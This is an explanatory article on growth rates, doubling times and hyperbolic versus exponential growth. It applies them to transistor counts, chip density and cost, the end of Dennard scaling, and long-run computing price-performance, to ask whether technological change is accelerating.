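# Long-run growth in transistors, computing power, world output and population as evidence about the pace of technological change

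## Growth rates, doubling times and the meaning of acceleration

Long-run growth series track one quantity over decades, centuries or millennia. Arguments about the pace of technological change often use three of them: the number of transistors (microscopic electronic switches) on a computer chip, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and the number of people alive. Some writers conclude from these series that technology is changing faster and faster, while others conclude that the trends have begun to run into limits.

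The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. That is one doubling every 2.03 years. This regular doubling is known as Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who first described it in 1965. World output in 2019 was $74 trillion at 1990 prices, twice the figure for 2000 according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). World population took nearly seven centuries to double from 250 million to 500 million, but only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to double from 2.5 billion to 5 billion. The doubling time has since lengthened, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023).

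What any of this can prove about the pace of change depends on some simple mathematics, and in particular on what "accelerating" means.

### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity is the percentage by which it rises in a year. Over several years these percentages compound, because each rise applies to a base that earlier rises have enlarged. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Uneven development on a global scale* illustrates this with output per person in China, which rose 814%, from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010. Dividing 814% by 50 years gives about 16% a year, but the constant annual growth rate that produces the same rise is only 4.52%.

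The doubling time follows from the growth rate. If a quantity starts at y0 and grows continuously at a rate g, its value after t years is

y = y0 · e^(g·t)

where e is about 2.718. The quantity has doubled when e^(g·t) equals 2, which happens after ln 2 / g years, or 0.693 / g. At 3% a year that is 0.693 / 0.03, about 23 years. Because 0.693 is close to 0.70, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer, and economists call this shortcut the rule of 70.

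CORE Econ warns that the rule of 70 misleads when growth is very fast or uneven. Transistor counts that double every 2.03 years rise by about 41% a year, but 70 / 41 gives a doubling time of only 1.7 years. Uneven growth causes larger errors. At a steady 4.52%, Chinese output per person would have doubled every 15 or 16 years, but the first doubling after 1960 took 22 years and the next took 13.

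The average rate for 1960 to 2010 doesn't show that speeding-up, because it takes at least three data points to see whether a growth rate changed. The doubling time of 2.03 years for transistors has the same limitation, since it comes from the counts for 1971 and 2021 alone. The evidence that the doubling time stayed close to two years is in the data points between those dates.

### Five shapes of growth

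Linear growth adds the same amount every year, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In superexponential growth the percentage rises, so doubling times shorten. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises with a power of the quantity's size. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In the table below, all five start at 100 with an initial growth rate of 3% a year, compounded continuously.

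| Shape | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 50 | Growth rate in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 3 a year) | 100 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Exponential (constant 3%) | 100 | 135 | 182 | 246 | 448 | 3.0% |
| Superexponential (the rate itself grows by 2% a year) | 100 | 139 | 209 | 343 | 1,316 | 5.5% |
| Hyperbolic (the rate is proportional to size) | 100 | 143 | 250 | 1,000 | no value: infinite in year 33 | 30% |
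| Logistic (ceiling at 400) | 100 | 133 | 170 | 210 | 284 | 1.9% |

After ten years the five values lie between 130 and 143, too close to tell the curves apart using data as rough as most historical estimates. After thirty years the largest is more than five times the smallest. A short series is therefore weak evidence of the shape of growth, and the early part of a logistic curve is notoriously hard to distinguish from an exponential.

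Charts can help or mislead here. On an ordinary scale, equal heights stand for equal amounts, and every exponential curve seems to take off near its right-hand edge. Marginal Revolution University's *Growth Rates Are Crucial*, an online economics lesson, explains why: a 1% rise from 100 is 1, and a 1% rise from 1,000 is 10, so steady growth looks as if it were gathering speed. On a logarithmic scale equal heights stand for equal ratios, and the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives

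ln y = ln y0 + g·t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope g. A straight line on such a chart therefore means a constant growth rate, and a steeper line means a higher one. If the line bends upward, the growth rate is rising; if it bends downward, the growth rate is falling.

On a logarithmic scale, transistor counts since 1971 lie close to a straight line. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, plotted world population on the same kind of scale from the year 0 and found that it curved strongly upward until about 1970.

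A hyperbola can also look straight if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the time remaining until the date at which the formula gives infinity. The analyst has to choose that date before drawing the chart. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for world population. All three captured the later acceleration, though later dates fitted recent centuries better and early centuries worse. A straight line on this kind of chart is weaker evidence than one on an ordinary logarithmic chart, because the choice of date can help make the line straight.

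### The general growth equation

One equation covers most of these shapes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, takes it from a 1960 study of world population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues:

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

Here dy/dt is the amount added per year, s is a positive constant that sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

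g = s · y^B

If B is 0, the growth rate is s whatever the size of y, and growth is exponential. If B is −1, y gains the same amount, s, every year, and growth is linear. If B is 1, each doubling of y doubles its growth rate. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55 for world output, which would mean that each doubling of output raises its growth rate by almost half.

The choice of B reflects an idea about cause. Exponential growth needs no interaction between the parts of a system. For example, two towns that each grow by 2% a year also grow by 2% a year when counted together. A value of B other than 0 implies that the growth rate depends on size. Roodman explains that von Foerster and colleagues had two possibilities in mind. People may compete for limited resources, which slows growth as numbers rise, or they may copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up.

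Any value of B above 0 has a strange consequence. To see it, put the terms in y on one side and the terms in t on the other:

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrating from the present value y0 gives

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when t = y0^(−B) / (s·B). But y^(−B) can approach zero only if y grows without limit, so y goes to infinity at that moment. Since the present growth rate is g = s · y0^B, the time left is

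1 / (B·g)

With growth at 3% a year, the time to the singularity is 33 years if B is 1, 67 years if B is 0.5 and 333 years if B is 0.1. Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive power, however small, leads to a singularity in finite time.

The quantity in the hyperbolic row of the table reaches infinity in finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, the next 4.2, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years for the same reason that the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

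Doubling times can keep shortening without leading to this result. In the superexponential row, each doubling adds about 1.4 percentage points to the growth rate. Doubling times shrink, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the curve has a finite value at every date. Roodman notes that growth in a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee can likewise keep accelerating without ever reaching a singularity. Anyone who uses past acceleration to predict a particular date for a singularity therefore needs to show that growth rates rose with a power of size.

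No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date at which it gives an infinite value. Johansen and Sornette interpret this singularity as a mathematical idealisation that signals a change of regime. They also show that explosive growth and growth that levels off are closely related. In the logistic equation, a population p grows at the rate r·(K − p), where r is a constant and K is the largest population its surroundings can support. If K is fixed, growth stops when p reaches it. But if a larger population invents better tools and farming methods, K may rise in proportion to p^δ, with δ greater than 1. K then outgrows p, the −p term becomes negligible, and the equation reduces to the general growth equation with B equal to δ. Whether such a system levels off or explodes depends on how fast K rises, which may not be clear from a record of p alone.

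### Two senses of acceleration

Much of the disagreement about acceleration arises because the word can mean an increase in either relative or absolute growth. Thorstad (2024) draws this distinction in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique of forecasts of runaway machine intelligence. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, because both are doublings, but it equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, because both add 1. Growth can therefore accelerate in absolute terms, with a larger increase each year, while the percentage rate stays the same.

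Every growing exponential increases by larger steps each decade, even though its growth rate is constant. The exponential row of the table gains 35 in its first decade, 47 in its second and 64 in its third, all at 3% a year. A hyperbola accelerates in both senses, because its steps get larger and its growth rate rises.

Moore's law describes acceleration only in the absolute sense. At one doubling every 2.03 years, the first doubling after 1971 added about 2,300 transistors to a chip, and the last doubling before 2021 added about 29 billion, but the growth rate stayed at roughly 41% a year. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) quotes the 1965 article, in which Moore saw no reason why the rate should not "remain constant for at least 10 years". The doubling time would have had to shrink, say from two years to one and then to six months, for chips to accelerate in the relative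 sense.

Exponential growth at a constant rate can still be very fast. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years needs only twenty. A person living through the faster process may well feel that everything is speeding up, and in absolute terms it is, because the quantity increases by a larger amount each year.

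Growth can also slow in percentage terms while the amount added each year stays roughly constant, as happened with world population. According to Our World in Data, the fifth, sixth and seventh billion people each took 12 to 13 years to add. This growth was nearly linear, so each billion was a smaller percentage increase than the one before.

### Fast, speeding up, and likely to continue

A growth series can serve as evidence for three different claims, each of which needs different support. The easiest to establish is that change was fast, which requires only two reliable measurements and something to compare them with. Transistor counts rose by about 41% a year over fifty years, world output by about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, and population by 2.2% a year at its peak in the early 1960s. Transistor counts grew by far the fastest, but they do not measure technology as a whole.

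Showing that change sped up in relative terms requires comparing growth rates from different periods. By this test, world output has accelerated over the very long run. Roodman puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, a rough figure obtained by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Growing from there to $74 trillion takes between fifteen and sixteen doublings, or one every 780 years on average, and the latest took only 19 years. Even if the ancient figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the average would still be many centuries, so the growth rate must have risen at some point. We cannot tell from these averages whether it rose smoothly or in a few jumps, or whether it is still rising.

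Showing that a trend will continue is even harder, because the data cover only the past. Thorstad gives the example of population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times exponentially or even hyperbolically. The United Nations now expects it to level off this century, so projecting the earlier growth forward would have been a mistake. Thorstad concludes that anyone who forecasts sustained rapid growth must give reasons beyond past growth.

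Extrapolation sometimes works. In 1965 Moore projected transistor counts ten years ahead from only a handful of data points, and the trend lasted for half a century. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues had about two thousand years of population estimates, but their formula required the growth rate to keep rising, and the rate began to fall within the decade.

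## Transistor counts and transistor density since 1971

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. Engineers wire transistors together into circuits that process signals representing 0 and 1. In standard designs, a circuit that adds one column of a binary sum uses 24 transistors, and a memory cell that stores one bit on a processor uses six. A chip's transistor count therefore roughly indicates how much it can do at once and how much data it can hold.

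An integrated circuit, or chip, is a set of transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers project patterns of light onto a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, and use the patterns to etch it and add material, layer after layer. They then cut the wafer into rectangular dies. All the transistors on a wafer go through the same steps together, so making them smaller, which fits more on each wafer, makes each one cheaper as long as the steps do not become much more expensive.

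### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's original observation was about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that the cost per component falls as components are added to a circuit, because they share the same package, but eventually rises again because fewer of the circuits come out working. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per circuit, counting resistors and diodes as well as transistors, and this number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The graph behind this forecast had only five data points, according to the trade publication EEJournal.

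Ten years later, complexity had indeed doubled about every year. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the increase down to see how long it could last. Complexity had doubled sixteen times since the first planar transistor of 1959, a factor of about 65,000. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser. Together these explained a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore credited the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had packed components more tightly and wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring.

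This third source of growth was nearly exhausted. The newest memory chips were already close to the tightest practical layout, and Moore thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. The other two sources showed no sign of slowing, but together they produced a doubling only every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that growth would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the 1970s.

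The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of Moore's law, notes that Moore's newer data also included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was predicting chip performance rather than transistor counts.

### Fifty-five years of transistor counts

The usual starting point is the Intel 4004 of 1971, the first commercially available single-chip microprocessor. Intel reports that it had 2,300 transistors, while the chip encyclopedia WikiChip lists 2,250. A recent endpoint is Rubin, an artificial intelligence processor that NVIDIA (2026) presented in January 2026. It has 336 billion transistors, according to the company's description of its design.

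Transistor counts rose from 2,250 in the Intel 4004 to 336 billion 55 years later, a factor of 149 million, or 27.2 doublings. That is one doubling every 2.0 years, and Intel's slightly higher figure for the 4004 gives the same result. This is close to the 2.03 years calculated from Our World in Data's figures for 1971 to 2021.

But the 4004 was a single die, while Rubin has two large compute dies that a fast connection joins into one processor. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* describes further small dies for input and output in the same package. Each compute die is as big as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, a size called the reticle limit.

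Transistor counts are also less exact than they look. In *Counting the transistors in the 8086 processor*, Shirriff (2023) traced every transistor in photographs of the 1978 Intel chip and found 19,618, although most sources give 29,000. Manufacturers often count every site where a transistor could be, but many sites in read-only memory stay empty, depending on the data stored there. The published figure for the 8086 is 48% too high, an error equal to 13 months of growth under Moore's law. Such an error hardly affects a growth rate estimated over 55 years, but it could considerably change one estimated over five.

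The doubling time depends more on the choice of the final chip. Rubin's count leaves out the memory stacked beside the compute dies, which would add 2.5 trillion transistors according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. Including them would shorten the doubling time to 1.8 years, but leaving them out is the fairer comparison because the 4004's main memory was also on separate chips. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors, which Cerebras makes by leaving almost a whole wafer uncut. Ending the series with that chip gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, while ending it with the A17, a 2023 Apple phone chip with 19 billion transistors, gives 2.3 years.

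All these results put the doubling time close to two years, so the long-run trend in transistor counts is well supported. A manufacturer can raise the count by making transistors smaller or by using more silicon, so the trend alone does not show what caused the growth.

### Density, area and the number of dies

The transistor count of a processor is the product of three numbers:

count = density × area of each die × number of dies

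When factors multiply, their doublings add, so the 27 doublings can be divided among the three factors. The 4004 measured 12 mm², according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*, so it had about 188 transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's earlier dies at the reticle limit measured 814 to 826 mm². If Rubin's two compute dies are about 820 mm² each and contain nearly all its transistors, their density is about 205 million per square millimetre.

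On these figures, 20 of the 27 doublings in transistor count came from higher density. The other 7, about a quarter of the total, came from using more silicon, with 6 from larger dies and 1 from the second die. Density has therefore doubled only about every 2.7 years since 1971.

The contributions also changed over time. The table compares pairs of chips, each with a single die.

| Period | Chips compared | Growth in count | Growth in area | Growth in density | Count doubled every | Density doubled every |
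|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1993 | Intel 4004 and Pentium | × 1,380 | × 24.5 | × 56 | 2.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 1993–2006 | Intel Pentium and Core 2 Duo | × 94 | × 0.49 | × 193 | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 2006–2014 | Intel Core 2 Duo and Core i7 (Haswell) | × 4.8 | × 1.24 | × 3.9 | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
| 2006–2014 | Nvidia G80 and GM204 | × 7.6 | × 0.83 | × 9.2 | 2.7 years | 2.5 years |
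| 2014–2025 | Nvidia GM204 and GB202 | × 17.7 | × 1.88 | × 9.4 | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 2014–2023 | Apple A8 and A17 | × 9.5 | × 1.17 | × 8.1 | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |

The Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million transistors on a die of 294 mm², more than 24 times the area of the 4004. Density had risen 56-fold since the 4004, but that alone would have doubled the count only every 3.8 years. Transistor counts stayed close to Moore's two-year schedule because chips also grew. The Core 2 Duo of 2006 was half the size of the Pentium, but density had doubled every 1.7 years since 1993, so the count still doubled every two years.

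Some of that gain in density came from using a larger share of the transistors for memory. The Pentium had 16 kilobytes of cache, the fast memory on a processor. At six transistors per bit, this took about 0.8 million transistors, a quarter of the total. The Core 2 Duo had 4 megabytes of cache, which took about 200 million of its 291 million transistors. Memory cells repeat one small pattern and pack more tightly than logic, the circuits that do the calculating, so a processor that is mostly memory is denser than one that is mostly logic, even if a factory makes both with the same equipment.

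From 2006 to 2014, the estimated doubling time of transistor density depends on which chips are used. It is 4.1 years for Intel's desktop processors but 2.5 years for Nvidia's graphics chips. Chips from the same year also differed widely in density. Apple's A8, a phone chip of 2014, had 22 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly three times as many as Intel's Haswell desktop chip. Depending on the pair of chips chosen, one could conclude that Moore's law had collapsed by 2014 or that it still held.

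The last two rows are more consistent. Nvidia's and Apple's chips have different purposes and very different sizes, but for both, the transistor count has doubled only every 2.7 or 2.8 years since 2014, and density every 3.0 to 3.4 years. Single dies have fallen behind the two-year doubling schedule, which Rubin meets partly because it has two dies.

### The recent slowdown in density

Manufacturers' own comparisons of successive processes avoid the problem of choosing which chips to compare. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others, says its N7 process packed logic three times as densely as its N16 process. The first phone chips made with N16 came out in 2015 and the first made with N7 in 2018, so logic density doubled about every 1.9 years.

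Recent steps have been much smaller. According to TSMC, N2P has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E. A14, which TSMC plans to produce from 2028, should be more than 20% denser than N2, or 23% denser according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. In April 2026 TSMC (2026) announced A13, due in 2029, which will reduce the area of an A14 design by 6%, and N2U, due in 2028, which will increase logic density by 2 to 3% over N2P.

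| Processes compared | Production years | Gain in logic density | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 2015 to 2018 | × 3 | 1.9 years |
| N3E to N2 | 2023 to 2025 | × 1.2 | 8 years |
| N2 to A14 | 2025 to 2028 | × 1.23 | 10 years |
| A14 to A13 | 2028 to 2029 | × 1.06 | 12 years |

The second row combines N2's production date with the gain for N2P, because the two processes share the same design rules. The last two rows are plans and could be delayed. Tom's Hardware reports that A16, another upcoming TSMC process, has moved from 2026 to 2027. Even if TSMC meets every date, logic density will grow by only 6 to 10% a year, compared with 44% a year between N16 and N7.

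Intel's recent gains have been larger. Its 14 nm process fitted about 37.5 million transistors into a square millimetre in 2014, compared with about 160 million for Intel 4 in 2023 and about 238 million for 18A in 2025. The increase from Intel 4 to 18A corresponds to a rate of doubling every 3.5 years. But Intel was partly catching up, since estimates already put TSMC's 2022 N3 process at around 315 million. From 2014 to 2025, Intel's density doubled every 4.1 years on average.

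Density growth has slowed even more for on-chip memory than for logic. A memory cell in TSMC's N3E process takes up 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in the N5 process, which entered production three years earlier. This matters because cache contains the majority of the transistors in most modern processors.

Apple's phone chips have fallen further below the estimated maximum transistor density of their manufacturing processes. The A12 of 2018 reached 86% of the maximum, the A14 of 2020 reached 78%, and the A17 of 2023 reached 58%. The maximum describes tightly packed logic, so the gap widens for a real chip when logic shrinks and memory does not.

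Memory has since begun to shrink again, but slowly. TSMC also publishes a "chip density" figure, which Tom's Hardware explains is for a mixture of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. N2P has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E but only 1.15 times the chip density. If the percentages are shares of area, the half of the chip that is not logic became about 10% denser.

Process names are no longer a guide to transistor density. In 1971 "10 micron" was the width of the lines on the 4004, but today's names don't measure any part of a transistor. On TSMC's 5 nm process, the average distance from one transistor to the next was about 76 nm at maximum density. If the names were still lengths, going from 3 nm to 2 nm would make a chip 2.25 times as dense, since density rises with the square of the reduction in length. Logic actually became 1.2 times as dense.

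Because density is growing so slowly, manufacturers have turned to packaging, which combines several dies in one product. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area of a single reticle. It plans to reach 14 times in 2028, enough for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory, and expects to reach 40 times in 2029. Growing from 5.5 to 14 in two years means doubling every 18 months, which is several times faster than logic density is growing.

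Manufacturers can also stack dies. Makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, have stacked the most. A package that Micron introduced in 2022 holds sixteen dies with 232 layers of memory cells each, and about 5.3 trillion transistors in all. Logic dies are harder to stack than flash dies because they produce more heat. TSMC expects to stack dies from its A14 process in 2029.

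Packaging and stacking can keep the number of transistors per product rising for years. But each extra die costs about as much to make as the one before, so adding dies doesn't make transistors cheaper the way shrinking them did.

### Does the cost of a transistor still fall?

Cost was central to Moore's 1965 article, and Intel's *Press Kit* still includes it, defining Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a chip's cost stays the same while its transistor count doubles, the cost per transistor halves.

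When a new process makes wafers more expensive, the cost per transistor falls only if density rises by a larger percentage than the price. Evidence on wafer prices is thin. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reported rumours that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer, and that N3B, an earlier version of the 3 nm process, cost more still.

At that price, the change in cost per transistor depends on the kind of transistor. Memory cells did not shrink between N5 and N3E, so each bit of cache became about 35% more expensive. For logic, estimated maximum density rose by 84% from N5 to the original 3 nm process, which would make a transistor about 27% cheaper if the same 35% price increase applied. The true saving was probably smaller, because the original process was more expensive than N3E. At Moore's pace, the cost would have fallen by about 65% over those three years.

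Measured across the complete chip, Apple's A17 was 31% denser than the A15 and 37% denser than the A14, both of which used the 5 nm process. With a price increase of at least 35%, the cost per transistor stayed about the same or rose slightly.

These calculations leave out the share of defective chips and the cost of design, and wafer prices on an older process may fall over time, so the results are too rough to show whether the average transistor became slightly cheaper or slightly more expensive. But unless the reported prices are far too high, its cost almost certainly no longer halves every two years.

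### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022, two chief executives disagreed within days of each other about whether Moore's law still held. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, defending the prices of new graphics cards, said the law was dead because wafers had become much more expensive and buyers could no longer expect chips to get cheaper. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive and predicted that the number of transistors in a package would rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030.

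Huang and Gelsinger can both be right, because Huang meant transistors per dollar and Gelsinger meant transistors per package. Gelsinger's forecast amounts to a doubling every 2.4 years, a little slower than Moore's law, even though transistors per package is the measure most favorable to that law. The transistor count of Nvidia's leading processor has grown faster, from 80 billion in 2022 to 336 billion in 2026. That is a doubling every 1.9 years, although one of the two doublings came from adding a second die.

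Judged by density, the answer lies between these two. Transistors are still shrinking, but the density of TSMC's logic is now on course to double about once a decade. Moore's 1965 standard was the number of components that gives the lowest cost per component, and by that standard the law has at least slowed severely. A package with ten dies doesn't meet it just because it contains more transistors.

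Some in the industry treat the slowdown as another revision of Moore's law. Brian Krzanich, a former head of Intel, cited Moore's 1975 change of the doubling time from one year to two as a precedent for lengthening it again. Mollick (2006) had contrasted such revisions with other people's praise of the law as "the only stable ruler" for companies. If people can revise the doubling time whenever growth slows, no slowdown can refute the law, and it is no longer a useful prediction.

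The two-year doubling of transistor counts is therefore good evidence of sustained exponential growth but weaker evidence about the underlying technology, because the count kept rising at nearly the same rate while the sources of growth changed. Larger chips supplied almost half of the doublings up to 1993, higher density supplied all of them from 1993 to 2006, and Rubin stayed on schedule only by adding a second die. Chipmakers also needed ever more research to keep the count rising. The count is also a poorer guide to speed than it once was, because since the mid-2000s power use has no longer fallen in proportion to transistor size. A chip with twice as many transistors may not be able to run them all at full speed without overheating.

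## Computing power per dollar, per watt and in total

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them used no more power than an older chip of the same size. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. While it lasted, computers got faster as their transistor counts rose. Since it ended in the mid-2000s, a computer's performance has depended much more on how designers use the extra transistors, and on its owner's budget and electricity supply.

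### How Dennard scaling worked and why it ended

Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old length and lower the voltage by the same factor. Each transistor then takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area, so twice as many fit on a chip. The gate stores electric charge, and its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) depends on its area divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it, which comes to 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7. The energy of one switching operation is proportional to

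capacitance × voltage²

and so falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.34. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, which allows the chip's clock, the signal that paces its operations, to run 1.4 times as fast. Power is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second, so each transistor uses about half its old power. Since it also takes up half the area, power per square millimetre stays the same.

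Leakage current limited how far engineers could lower the supply voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and to keep it fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers must lower the threshold too. But a little current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold is lowered. By the early 2000s leakage accounted for a substantial share of the power a processor used, and manufacturers largely stopped lowering the supply voltage at around one volt.

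| Effect of one shrink to 0.7 of the length | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.34 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

At a fixed voltage, raising clock speeds at the earlier rate would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre with every shrink, so manufacturers held clock speeds at a few billion ticks a second. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat from each square millimetre rises by 40% per shrink unless some transistors run slowly or stay off. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to shortly afterwards.

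### Many cores and specialised chips

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. More cores help when parts of a task can run at the same time, but much less when each step depends on the one before. If a tenth of a program's work must be done in sequence, no number of cores can make it run more than ten times as fast as it would on one core.

Coyle and Hampton measured the difference with scores from SPEC, an industry body that times processors on real programs. SPEC's speed scores measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, and its rate scores measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Speed scores began to improve more slowly around 2005, while rate scores kept improving at their earlier pace until about 2015. For programs that work with whole numbers, the estimates imply that the rate a dollar could buy was about 530 times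 higher in 2022 than in 2000, but the speed was only about 22 times higher.

Specialised chips take the same approach further. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, have thousands of small units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, consists mostly of such arithmetic. Developers have used GPUs for it since about 2010, and Google later designed tensor processing units (TPUs) specifically for it. Developers also gain speed by using less precise numbers, since a circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs far fewer transistors than one for 32-bit numbers. These methods do little to speed up a program that needs high precision or must work step by step.

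### Computing costs since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the longest series on the cost of computing. It begins with calculation by hand and compares 253 computing devices up to 2006. The unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds.

No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus combined several. He scored machines up to the Second World War mainly on how fast they could add. For computers up to about 1975, he used a formula that combines calculation time, memory and the time taken for input and output, and for later computers he used benchmark programs. Reference machines link the scales. For example, the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, is rated at one million instructions per second on a standard industry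 scale and at about 150 million times manual speed on Nordhaus's. The cost of a device includes interest and depreciation of 10% a year each, spread over 2,000 hours of use, plus running costs.

By 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about 7 trillion. Nearly all of this improvement happened after 1945.

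| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing, compounded continuously | Price-performance doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

A statistical test placed the break in the trend in 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Relays and vacuum tubes were then beginning to replace mechanical calculators, which had been perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Price-performance was therefore growing very fast two decades before Moore's 1965 article, and later it grew faster than transistor counts. Growth has been uneven since the break, speeding up again in the mid-1980s after a slow period that Nordhaus could not explain.

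Splicing could distort such a series if small errors at each join added up. As a check, Nordhaus had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test, and 410 billion times as fast by the spliced index. A 15% gap is trivial after nearly 39 doublings, but the check covers only arithmetic. For other work, the choice of benchmark matters more. Among 30 computers released over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, performance per dollar grew by 38% a year on one benchmark and by 24% on another.

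The prewar figures are much less reliable. Nordhaus considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of 32 early technologies, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. An error that large between 1900 and 1945 would change the yearly rate by 2.4 percentage points, enough to turn a 0.6% fall in cost into a 3% fall or a rise. It could not explain a jump to 45%, so the acceleration is well established despite the uncertainty about the prewar rate.

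Splicing also affects the shape of the curve. A technology that stops improving drops out of the series once a better one arrives, so the series can keep rising as mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes are replaced. It shows how well engineers have found replacements, but not how much any one technology can improve. Since 1971, however, almost all the growth in Nordhaus's series has come from a single technology, the microprocessor.

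### Price-performance since 2000

Coyle and Hampton continued the series to 2022, using the prices of processor chips instead of complete computers. They report growth in base-10 logarithms, so their figure of 19.5% a year for 2000 to 2005 means that costs fell by 36% a year. The price-performance of ordinary processors doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022. The last figure depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks, which measures speed on calculations with fractions, because the cost of performance on that benchmark rose. The other three together give a doubling time of 7.7 years, which is still a sharp slowdown.

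GPU price-performance grew faster than that of ordinary processors, doubling every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. An index of all computing therefore depends on how much weight GPUs get. Overall price-performance after 2015 doubled every 16 years if the GPU share reached 5% by 2022, and every 3.6 years if it reached 50%. The older series shows moderate growth if GPUs are spliced onto it, but almost none if it continues with ordinary processors.

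AI chips have since improved faster. From 2023 to 2025, the computing power that the average dollar bought grew by 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip, weighted by sales. With only twelve quarters of data, the doubling time could be from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much computing power per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which also works out at a doubling every 1.7 years.

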